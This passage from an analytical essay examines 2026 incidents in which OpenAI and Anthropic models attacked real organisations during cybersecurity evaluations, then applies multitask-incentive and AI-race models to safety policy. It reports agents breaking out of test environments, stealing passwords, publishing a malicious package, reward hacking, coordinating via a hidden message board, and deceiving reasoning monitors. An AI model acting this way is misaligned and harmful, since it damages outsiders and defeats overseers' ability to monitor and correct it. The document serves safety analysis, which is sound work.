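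| Security staff, 8–19 July | Catch attacks leaving OpenAI's network | An alarm that connected the agents with Hugging Face |
| Training staff | Reward only the intended solutions | Reports that agents were earning rewards by probing computers around them |

The third row is the most informative. On-call staff had identified the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says its existence was not apparent to the leaders who handled the July emergency and were deciding whether to restart.

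Three of the four kinds of unsafe control action that Thomas listed appear in this case. On 27 June, staff didn't stop a test they should have stopped. On 7 July, they ended a protective pause too soon, since agents were back on the internet the following day. On 19 July, they acted too late to protect the company's passwords.

Part of the problem was a lack of authority. OpenAI plans to specify which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must join the response, and who may pause a test or approve its return. Staff who can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false are now expected to pause the activity. On 27 June the default was to continue, and the test went on because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. OpenAI also claims that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate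 already knowing what the monitoring had to find.

ExploitGym was safety work, because OpenAI uses such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. It was a precaution that led to an accident, as was the zirconium in the Fermi reactor.

OpenAI calls the incident a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time and messages between agents. None of these was especially rare. No model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and its creators had said that some might be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May. OpenAI wanted persistent models because long, difficult jobs require persistence. The combination resembles the accidents Perrow described, but a company that had listed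 its own observations in one place could have foreseen much of it.

Stopping the test on 27 June might only have postponed the attack. OpenAI rebuilt the compromised service on 5 and 6 July and closed the weaknesses it had found, but agents had a new message board running on 8 July. Rebuilding the service did not change what the prototype model behind many of these agents had learned. The prototype had trained during the weeks when the earlier board was in use, and OpenAI found that training had rewarded this kind of behaviour.

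### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's announcement on 21 July. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. Irregular, a start-up that builds and runs cybersecurity tests, had supplied the test environment. In each of the six runs, the model was told to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

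- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It took passwords and got into a database. In all four runs it recognised that the company was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library from which programmers install Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it.
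- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But the connection was open, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Neither company knew it was open. Leveson and colleagues had described this kind of gap between two decision-makers.

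A competitor's accident prompted Anthropic to begin its search on 23 July. It had identified all three incidents by the next day, so the evidence was fairly easy to find. The earliest incident dated from April, which means the evidence had been in the records for about three months before anyone looked for it. Nobody at the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

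The quick search also missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic disclosed in a later assessment. It happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and the same supplier. Staff came across it in August while assembling records for METR. They then widened the search to about 481 million records, of which 9.2 million needed a closer look, and found no other cases as serious as these four.

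Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (late August 2026) admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company could have confirmed before each test that the connection was closed, told the models which systems they were allowed to attack, or had a monitor watch the tests as they ran. Any of these might have prevented a misunderstanding with a supplier from leading to an incident.

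In April, Anthropic had started a company-wide effort to strengthen the defences of its own systems, and it moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work. But the effort missed evaluations, especially those that outside firms ran, and Anthropic's models did their damage from other organisations' systems.

### One supplier, several customers

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face did not involve Irregular, as ComplexDiscovery points out, but a second OpenAI incident did. In early August, OpenAI disclosed in an announcement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) that a model had attacked a real website during one of Irregular's tests, again because a fictional target happened to have a real domain name. Meta then disclosed that one of its models had breached a company in an Irregular test. By 7 August, Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) had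 listed three leading developers whose models had compromised outsiders during Irregular's tests. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reports that Irregular's website also names Google as a customer, but this doesn't show that a Google model did anything similar.

Safety engineers call this a common cause, a single fault that disables several things people expected to fail independently. For example, the second O-ring on Challenger's boosters was a backup, but the failure of the first ring caused it to fail too.

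When companies share a supplier, one mistake can affect all of them at once. To use hypothetical figures, suppose three companies each hire a different tester, and each tester has a 5 per cent chance of leaving a connection open in a given year. If the mistakes are independent, all three companies will be affected in the same year once in 8,000 years on average (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05). If they all hire the same tester and it makes the same mistake for everyone, that will happen once in 20 years on average.

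Each company's own risk is 5 per cent either way, so none of them has an obvious reason to object to sharing. A specialist may make fewer mistakes than a company would alone, and can correct a fault for all its customers at once. But customers who share a supplier lose the chance to compare results from different testers. With different testers, one company might have noticed that its models behaved strangely in one environment and normally in another. These customers are also competitors, who don't usually show each other their test records.

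The extent of the fault is still in dispute. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that all the disclosures concern one underlying issue from a single test scenario. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's July account, in which each of the three incidents involved a different scenario. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that Irregular gave no total for the incidents and used words such as "several" and "a handful". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told the site that incidents with a shared root cause are still separate incidents. Even if Irregular's explanation is correct, it isn't very reassuring, because it would mean that one faulty scenario was enough to affect three of the world's leading AI developers.

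Irregular also argued that ordinary monitoring tools work badly on its tests because they flag offensive behaviour, which is what the tests consist of. OpenAI's on-call staff had much the same difficulty in June. The problem is real, but solving it is a large part of what customers pay a testing company to do.

### Flawed training environments

An open connection explains how a model could reach a real company but not why it would keep attacking one. Anthropic has looked to reinforcement learning for part of the explanation. Each task in this kind of training has an environment, made up of the computer the model works on and the program that scores the result. If a flaw in the environment lets a model earn the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking, the model may learn to look for flaws.

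In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after noticing that the model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding many disclaimers. Staff went back to a version from before these habits appeared, changed the training environments and resumed training.

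By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could check them. An automated review flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to rule on each flag, and the queue was growing. In April the company stopped all changes to the environments for about a month while staff rebuilt the system. They flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for faults such as exploitable scoring and broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repairs.

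Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which kept the flawed environments in training longer. A reviewer with a long queue, whose colleagues want their environments back, has a reason to dismiss a doubtful flag. Anthropic doesn't say this is why reviewers dismissed the correct flags, but it has since tightened the criteria for dismissing one.

To find out what such flaws can do, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments that models had exploited in training or that reviewers had found exploitable. It then put the model into simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack simulated companies. It would also tamper with its own reward, and give advice on building bioweapons when doing so would satisfy a scoring program. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's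 public models behaved much better in the cybersecurity simulations.

This is good evidence that reward hacking can produce a model that does harm to finish a task, but weaker evidence about the July incidents. Another AI model simulated the outside world, and all 80 environments had a known flaw, compared with a little over one in ten in Anthropic's normal training before repairs. Anthropic suspected in August that the flaws remaining in its environments had contributed to the incidents. Its later assessment found no single root cause. One fault it identified was a form of self-deception, in which the models tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue the task. This tendency did not become more common during training, so flawed environments may explain it less well than they explain the models' recklessness.

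OpenAI found a similar pattern when it reviewed the training behind its prototype. One agent had to recreate software without seeing the original, but it obtained the original, copied it and received the reward. During one training run, agents probed the computers around them more and more often, particularly when the tools they expected were missing or broken.

### The model or the company

System safety researchers such as Kroll and colleagues would attribute these incidents to the organisations, while alignment researchers attribute them partly to the models. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the Hugging Face attack a "major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay.

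In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software and instructions around a model. At the end of August it revised this view, naming problems with both operational security and alignment. It concluded that the models were misaligned and said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said about them.

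The change came largely from experiments on Mythos 5. Researchers restarted the model partway through its attack and edited the evidence it saw. When the evidence made it clearer that the target was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more readily but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the task history, were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system. Mythos 5 seems to have been able to recognize that the target was real, and to have reasoned itself out of that conclusion.

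Two further comparisons help separate the model's effect from that of its surroundings, as the Durham study did by putting two kinds of team on the same coal seam. One kept the surroundings constant and changed the model. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to do something severely harmful in roughly 80 per cent of attempts, compared with roughly 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The network was the same for all three models, so network security can't explain the difference.

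The other comparison changed the models' surroundings. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that ordinary customers get, so the models' dispositions can't explain everything either. We can't tell which factor is larger, because the two results come from different companies and OpenAI calls its own preliminary. A hundredfold reduction would also leave some risk in a test of this size. By a crude calculation, seven of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would still have done so.

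The organisational account explains why the trouble lasted so long. It covers the alarm that didn't stop the test, the early restart, the single layer of defence and the supplier nobody was checking. Anthropic itself believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been properly isolated. But isolation is a remedy for tests. A company can cut off an agent it is testing, whereas an agent that customers pay to book flights or repair websites has to use the internet, and its behaviour there depends partly on its dispositions. The organisational account also has little to say about why one Claude model stopped when it realised that its target was real and another didn't. (Even the model that stopped may have been lucky. When Anthropic reran its later steps, it usually carried on.)

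The alignment account explains why agents returned to the internet within days of OpenAI's repairs, and why so many cheated when their tasks were impossible. It leaves out how the models acquired these dispositions. They learned to exploit flaws because people built flawed environments, and Anthropic's flawed ones stayed in use because the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. A weekly limit on new training environments would have been an organisational measure, but it would also have changed the model.

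*Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that even Anthropic gives safety too little priority, judged by its own business interests over the next year. If that is right, better training methods won't help much unless someone has time to apply them.

The model can also weaken the organisation's controls. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen worked reliably. But those that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led them to classify the target as simulated. In Leveson's terms, the controller meant to check the agent ended up with the agent's false picture of the situation.

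Independent evidence is much better about the agents than about the companies. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 complete records of agents' work, although they had to leave much of the reading to AI models, which made mistakes. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but METR says the report notes any omission important to its conclusions. The agreement excluded from the investigation the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its response and how the behaviour arose in training. The dates and decisions in the control analysis therefore rest on OpenAI's own account. In late July, just before it reached that agreement, METR had called for broader investigations that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and examine whether a developer's remedies would work, as The Decoder reported. METR's agreement with Anthropic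 runs for at least eight weeks and allows employees to share confidential information with the investigators.

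## Why measured results and rivals crowd out safety effort

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's reviewers had a growing queue of suspicious training environments to check. A company can count the environments a team delivers each week, but not the bad habits that careful review keeps out of a model. One economic theory predicts that when an employer needs both kinds of work but can reward only the kind it can count, employees will put less effort into the other. Another theory, about teams racing to build the same technology, suggests that a company might understand this problem and still be afraid to fix it because it could fall behind its rivals.

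### Rewarding one task out of two

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they can measure output well and their staff would respond strongly to a bonus. (The "principal" in the title is an employer and the "agent" is an employee, not an AI system.) Their answer was that most jobs combine several tasks, and a bonus for one task affects the others. A school that pays teachers according to test scores will get more work on the basic skills in the test, but it may get less on creative thinking, which the test leaves out. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, even gave her geography classes answers to the statewide test to improve her own rating.

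Their model rests on these assumptions:

- The employee divides effort among several tasks. The employer benefits from the effort but can't observe it.
- For some tasks the employer sees a signal of performance, which includes random error. Other tasks give no signal.
- Pay is a fixed sum plus a bonus in proportion to the signals.
- The employee dislikes risk, so a bonus that depends partly on luck costs the employer extra.
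- Effort comes out of a single pool. Its personal cost depends only on the total, so attention to one task makes attention to another more costly.
- People will do a certain amount of work without any bonus, and will divide it as the employer asks.

Suppose there are two tasks. Call the effort on the measured task t₁, the effort on the unmeasured task t₂ and the bonus rate *a*. The employee chooses t₁ and t₂ to make this as large as possible:

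a·t₁ − C(t₁ + t₂)

*C* is the personal cost of the work. Moving an hour from the unmeasured task to the measured one leaves total hours unchanged, so *C* stays the same while pay rises by *a*. The employee therefore gains by moving every hour, however small the bonus. Without a bonus, the employee gains nothing by moving hours and is content to do both tasks.

If a job is worthless unless the employee does some of the unmeasured task, the employer's best contract is a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that this holds even when the employee doesn't mind risk.

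Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer builds training environments and also checks their scoring for flaws. The company can count the environments but can't measure how carefully the engineer checks them. On a fixed salary, the engineer puts 5 units of effort into each task. The value to the company is the product of the two, 5 × 5 = 25, because an environment with broken scoring is useless, and checking is useless without an environment to check.

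The company then adds a bonus for each environment, hoping for 6 units of each kind of effort and a value of 36. The engineer's total effort rises from 10 to 12 units, but all 12 go into building, so the company pays more for work it can't use, with a value of 12 × 0 = 0.

Real engineers have consciences and might keep some effort for checking. But keeping one of the 12 units would produce only 11 × 1 = 11, still less than half the original value of 25. Getting back to 25 would take about 2.7 units of checking. The result also depends on multiplying the two efforts. If the company could add them instead, the bonus would raise the value from 10 to 12. So the theory is most worrying where the unmeasured task is essential to the job.

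For less extreme cases, in which an employee does some of each task whatever the bonus, Holmstrom and Milgrom give a formula for the best bonus rate. In simplified notation it is

a = (B₁ − d·B₂) / (1 + r·σ²·k)

B₁ is what one more hour on the measured task is worth to the employer, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. The number *d* is how many hours of unmeasured work the employee drops for each extra hour of measured work. In the denominator, *r* is the employee's dislike of risk, σ² is the random error in the measure, and *k* is how much the bonus has to rise to get another hour of measured work.

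Suppose the measure is perfect, so the denominator equals 1, and that B₁ is 3 and B₂ is 4. If the tasks don't compete, *d* is 0 and the best bonus rate is 3. If each extra hour of building displaces half an hour of checking, *d* is 0.5 and the best rate falls to 3 − (0.5 × 4) = 1. If it displaces three-quarters of an hour, the best rate is zero, so the employer should ignore the measure even though it is perfect. Beyond that, the company would do better to penalise building. When doing one task makes the other easier, *d* is negative and the bonus should be larger than if the tasks didn't affect each other.

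The evidence in the 1991 article is indirect and comes from ordinary business. Fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 per cent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. A franchise holder kept at least 90 per cent of sales, while the manager of a nearly identical company-owned restaurant typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute the difference to ownership. The franchise holder owns the restaurant's long-term value and won't damage it to raise one month's sales, whereas a manager with a large sales bonus might.

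### Remedies, and where they fail

An employer can weaken the incentive by going back to a flat salary, which restores the 25 in the illustration. But the employer controls only its own bonuses, so most of the incentive remains if an engineer's reputation, next job offer and shares in the company all depend on visible results. The employer also loses the extra effort that a bonus draws out.

Alternatively, the employer can separate the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that each task should have one person responsible for it, and that even two identical employees should have jobs that differ as much as possible in how easy they are to measure. One employee takes the tasks that are hard to measure, with weak bonuses and a lighter load, while the other takes the easily measured tasks, with strong bonuses. At an AI company, this would mean a salaried team that checks environments and another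 team that earns bonuses for building them.

Assigning the two tasks to different people fails when both are part of the same piece of work, because a worker can always trade care for speed within it. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can sort tasks into jobs. The Durham coal study suggests another difficulty, because the separately paid groups there made extra work for one another. Builders who earn a bonus per environment likewise have no reason to make the checkers' job easy. The 1991 model leaves out this possibility because it assumes that one person's haste never increases another person's work.

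When separate teams do safety and capabilities work, they still compete for chips and calendar time, which a manager has to divide between them. If the board judges that manager by launches and revenue, the manager faces the same choice as an engineer who does both jobs, but on a larger scale.

Better measures allow stronger rewards, because the best bonus in the formula rises as the error σ² falls. But a new measure can be as narrow as the old one. A company that pays testers for each flaw they find will probably get reports of many small flaws, because a dangerous one may take a month to find and earns the same payment. Staff can also manipulate a measure, as the teacher in Greenville did.

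Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider rules, because an employer can encourage a task by removing the alternatives as well as by rewarding it. They regard the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a sensible response to work that is hard to measure. For example, an AI company could forbid product managers to borrow testers in the month before a launch, or require a release gate. The company wouldn't have to measure the harm averted to use such a rule, but it would need someone to enforce it who doesn't gain from waiving it.

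### What an AI company can count

Capabilities work produces results that managers can measure quickly. A company can score a new model overnight on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems, and compare it directly with rivals' models. Revenue figures come in every month, and everyone knows whether the company met a release date.

Companies have no number for the harm that safety work prevents. When a safeguard works, nothing happens, and usually nothing would have happened without it either. Suppose a monitor cuts the yearly chance of a serious accident from 4 per cent to 2 per cent. Over ten years, a company with the monitor has an 82 per cent chance of a clean record, compared with 66 per cent for a company without it. Ten years is far longer than anyone will wait to decide on a budget, and even then, if both companies had clean records, they could learn little from them about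 whether the monitor was worth its cost. This is one reason drift is hard to notice.

Measurability also affects which dangers get the closest attention. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A danger must meet five conditions to become a "Tracked Category", and one is that somebody can test for it. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement qualified. OpenAI put other dangers on a separate list for further research, including a model's ability to carry out a long attack without human direction and its tendency to undermine safeguards.

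Fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without human direction. OpenAI had already promised to develop better tests for this danger, and it required a report on safeguards against misaligned models for any model that reached a high level in a tracked category. It's sensible not to set a numerical limit on something nobody can measure. But staff who have a threshold to test against before a launch will naturally spend more time on it than on a danger that has none.

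Some safety work produces measurable results. Anthropic could measure how often its models did something severely harmful in a reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, and rewarding a lower rate would be reasonable if nobody could train a model to pass that particular test. Some capabilities research is also hard to measure. A researcher with an idea that may produce results in four years competes badly with a colleague who can raise a benchmark score within a week. The multitask problem therefore predicts that work without visible results will lose out, whether it concerns safety or capabilities, and much of the most important safety work is of that kind.

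### A race in which caution costs time

A company could still accept worse measured results for a year in exchange for more careful work, but its willingness to do so depends on what its rivals will do in the meantime. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) made a simple model of that decision in *Racing to the Precipice*.

Several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

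A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. It doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster if *e* is 1. A team that sincerely believes its rival would misuse powerful AI has a high *e*, even if it doesn't dislike that rival.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The runner-up has two options.

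- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, so this is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up.
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety. To win, it must go just below *s* − Δ. It then succeeds with about that probability, so this is worth about *s* − Δ.

The runner-up holds back as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses exactly that level, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1:

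s = min(1, Δ/e)

The leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result without the intermediate algebra, and explain that at this level the runner-up's gain from winning doesn't make up for the extra risk.

With a lead of 0.3 and the maximum enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the runner-up could overtake by setting its own safety level just under 0.2. It would do so because it values a rival's victory at nothing, and an almost 20 per cent chance of its own success is better than that.

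If the lead stays at 0.3 but enmity is halved to 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent. The runner-up would get 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 by letting the leader win and 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 by overtaking, so it has nothing to gain by reducing its own safety level. The risk falls only because the teams mind each other's success less, since their skill and natural caution are unchanged.

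### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when the teams know less. In one version, each team knows only its own capability. In another, teams don't know even that. The researchers thought this second version was close to the real situation in 2013, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build.

The formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and a maximum. Skill matters more relative to risk-taking when the maximum is 2 than when it is 1.

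| What the teams know | Maximum capability 1 | Maximum capability 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 33% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 42% |

A team that doesn't know its own capability or its rivals' can't tell whether cutting safety would decide the race, so it has less reason to do so. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, but it then wins only if every other team is weak too. When every team's capability is public, even a very strong leader takes risks if a rival is close behind.

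When enmity between teams is low and skill matters little, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. Teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, are always at least as safe as either.

Adding teams usually raises the danger as well. When teams have no information and the maximum capability and enmity are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five.

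The race model is very simple, and its simplifications make the race between AI companies look harsher than it is. It has a single finishing line, whereas companies release one AI system after another and can recover from coming second. It also assumes that every unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, but Leveson's simulation of NASA's Moon programme suggested that early safety work can save time. The model also leaves out the possibility that customers may prefer the safer product.

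Other simplifications in the model make the danger look milder. In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but OpenAI's prototype did its damage in a test and was never meant for release. The model also leaves out everyone who isn't racing. It assumes that a team that causes a disaster loses everything it cares about, whereas most of the harm from a real company's accident may fall on outsiders. Nobody has measured a lead or the enmity between rivals on the model's scales, so the formula is useful for seeing whether caution rises or falls as a rival gets closer, but not for estimating how much caution remains.

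### Rivals in the rulebook

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written their competitors into their safety policies. OpenAI did so in April 2025, when it added a section on "marginal risk" to its framework. If another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and it set three further conditions:

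- the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly
- its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim

OpenAI's reason is that a rival's careless release would raise overall risk and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. If anyone can already get dangerous help from one company's model, a second company prevents less harm by refusing the same request. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the policy, presents the clause as a response to changes among the leading developers.

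The argument is correct but incomplete. The third condition prevents the simplest race to the bottom. Two companies with this clause couldn't keep undercutting each other, because each would have to stay safer than the other. But both could still lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer in the industry. The condition about overall risk protects less than it seems to, because each company judges only its own change. If five companies relax their rules and each adds a little risk, each may truthfully report that its own contribution was not meaningful.

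Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the marginal-risk clause soon after its publication. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) object to the whole policy for the reason given in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. The clause is a fair example of the problem, since a requirement that the company may lower is not a guarantee. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the 2025 wording may not last.

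Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It argued that when one careful developer stops and the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most capable models.

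This puts into company policy something close to the race model's result, that a developer can wait when it has a large lead but not when a rival is just behind. OpenAI's clause depends on how careful its rivals are, while Anthropic's policy depends on how close its rivals are.

Admitting this openly has some merit. A pledge that executives would abandon under pressure gives outsiders false confidence, and a lone pause might put a less careful company in front. But every company can make the same argument, and each is likely to think of itself as the careful one. A pledge to stop is also most useful when stopping would mean losing ground to rivals, because a company with a comfortable lead might have waited anyway. Anthropic removed the pledge for close races, where the race model predicts the least caution.

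OpenAI and Anthropic have not behaved exactly as the model predicts. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, and Anthropic delayed pre-training of new models by six weeks. But OpenAI's pause followed a series of security incidents, so the company may have been protecting itself as well as the public.

### Attempts to slow down together

If no company dares to slow down alone, the natural answer is for several to slow down together. The race model can show what such an agreement would have to achieve. In the earlier case, with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6. Suppose both teams promise to keep their safety at 0.9.

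| | Value to the leader | Value to the runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Both keep the agreement | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| The runner-up breaks it and wins | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Both teams gain from the agreement. But if the leader keeps its promise, the runner-up can gain another 0.15 by cutting its safety to just under 0.6 and winning. An agreement holds only if the expected penalty for cheating is larger than that gain. If inspectors would catch half of all cheats, the penalty has to be above 0.3.

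Several proposals in 2026 aimed at an agreement of this kind under the name "pacing", which means deliberately controlling how fast the most capable models improve. A letter that year was titled "Pacing the Frontier", and in September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would also bring in evaluators.

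Evaluators were a good place to start. They don't slow a company down much, so one company can accept them without falling behind. They also make cheating easier to detect, which would be necessary for any later agreement on the pace of development. But the companies promised only to let evaluators in, not to delay their work.

Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI also looked to governments that month for international standards, partly to solve "collective action problems", situations in which everyone would benefit from restraint but nobody gains by going first. OpenAI said no one should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without people, unless it can be done safely.

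In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called more specifically for developers to agree on common measures of AI progress and on how they would need to improve monitoring before crossing each threshold, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed this idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. These limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before it passed each threshold, beginning with evidence that it can still monitor what its models are doing.

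Altman and Brockman argue that common standards would let a company be careful without falling behind. They cite OpenAI's September pause, which they say came "at a real competitive cost" and without OpenAI knowing whether other developers had comparable standards.

They want to base the thresholds largely on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N pieces, in which the model gave the piece that actually came next a probability of pᵢ, it is

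perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

If a model gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one quarter every time, its perplexity is 4, the same as for a random guess among four equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Perplexity has serious problems as a common limit. Pachocki concedes that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and that it doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures for its own models come from internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.

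The multitask model also suggests that a limit on perplexity would discourage only the progress that perplexity measures. Companies would have a reason to move effort from pre-training to reinforcement learning and better tools, which can make a model far more capable without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI proposes to use other evaluations alongside perplexity, and the plan's success may depend more on those.

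In the race model, publishing capability figures also has a drawback, because teams that know they are nearly level take more risks. OpenAI described its figures as competitively sensitive. But Armstrong and colleagues pointed out that secrecy makes trust, and therefore agreement, harder. Sharing figures makes most sense once there is a limit they can be used to enforce. If companies share them for years without agreeing on a limit, they may only learn more accurately how close the race is.

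Altman and Brockman also leave open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. Amodei had proposed legislation on the pace of development a few hours before their post appeared, which suggests a possible answer.

### Cartels, China and newcomers

Competition law is an obstacle to any private agreement between rival companies. When rivals agree to hold back better products, customers ordinarily lose, and American law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement on how to test for dangerous behaviour is fairly easy to distinguish from a cartel, but an agreement that nobody will train a larger model before June is much harder to distinguish from one, even if everyone who signs it is sincere. Leading developers have already been accused of slowing progress. Business Today linked its report to another article about these accusations, headed "AI safety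 or market control?"

Legislation would remove much of this difficulty, because companies that obey the same law don't have to make a deal with one another. It would also let a regulator punish cheating, which the companies would struggle to do themselves. But passing a law takes longer than making a promise, and a capability threshold written into it could be out of date before the law came into force.

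One objection to a national law is that if American companies slow down and Chinese developers don't, the Americans may lose their lead without making the world any safer. The race model supports part of this objection. Suppose one American company is 0.1 ahead of another and 0.4 ahead of the nearest Chinese developer, with an enmity of 0.8 throughout. Without an agreement, the leader's safety is 0.1/0.8, or about 0.13. If the two American companies act as a single team, their nearest rival is 0.4 behind, and they can raise their safety to 0.4/0.8, or 0.5.

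The leaders can therefore gain from an agreement that China hasn't joined, but their lead can shrink while they wait. If the Chinese developer closes half the gap, their safety level falls to 0.25, which is still better than before. If it closes the whole gap, the level falls to zero. The objection is a good argument against an open-ended pause by one country, but a much weaker one against a short delay that the leaders use to improve their safeguards. It is also a reason to want the international standards that OpenAI and Amodei both asked for, although a government that doubts another country's compliance will be tempted to cheat, just as the runner-up is.

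Smaller companies complain instead that safety rules protect the leading companies. Some compliance costs are the same for every company. If tests and audits cost $100 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion spends 0.2 per cent of its revenue on them, while a start-up with revenue of $200 million spends half. A rule that applies only to the most capable models would spare most start-ups until they began to catch up. They would then face requirements that the leaders had helped to write, perhaps with thresholds based on a measure the leaders had chosen.

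Altman and Brockman say they want many companies to succeed, and that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. Armstrong and colleagues, however, found that fewer teams make the race safer in most versions of their model, and they recommended encouraging teams to merge. A rule that keeps newcomers out could therefore make the race less dangerous while giving the winners more power. To limit that power, legislators could use public funds to pay for small developers' tests, and have an independent body choose the measure and set the thresholds.

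## How the two kinds of work compete for staff

Tests, audits and release gates need people who understand large models, and most of those people could be building the next model instead. When managers want more safety staff quickly, they mostly have to take them from other projects.

### Why both sides want the same people

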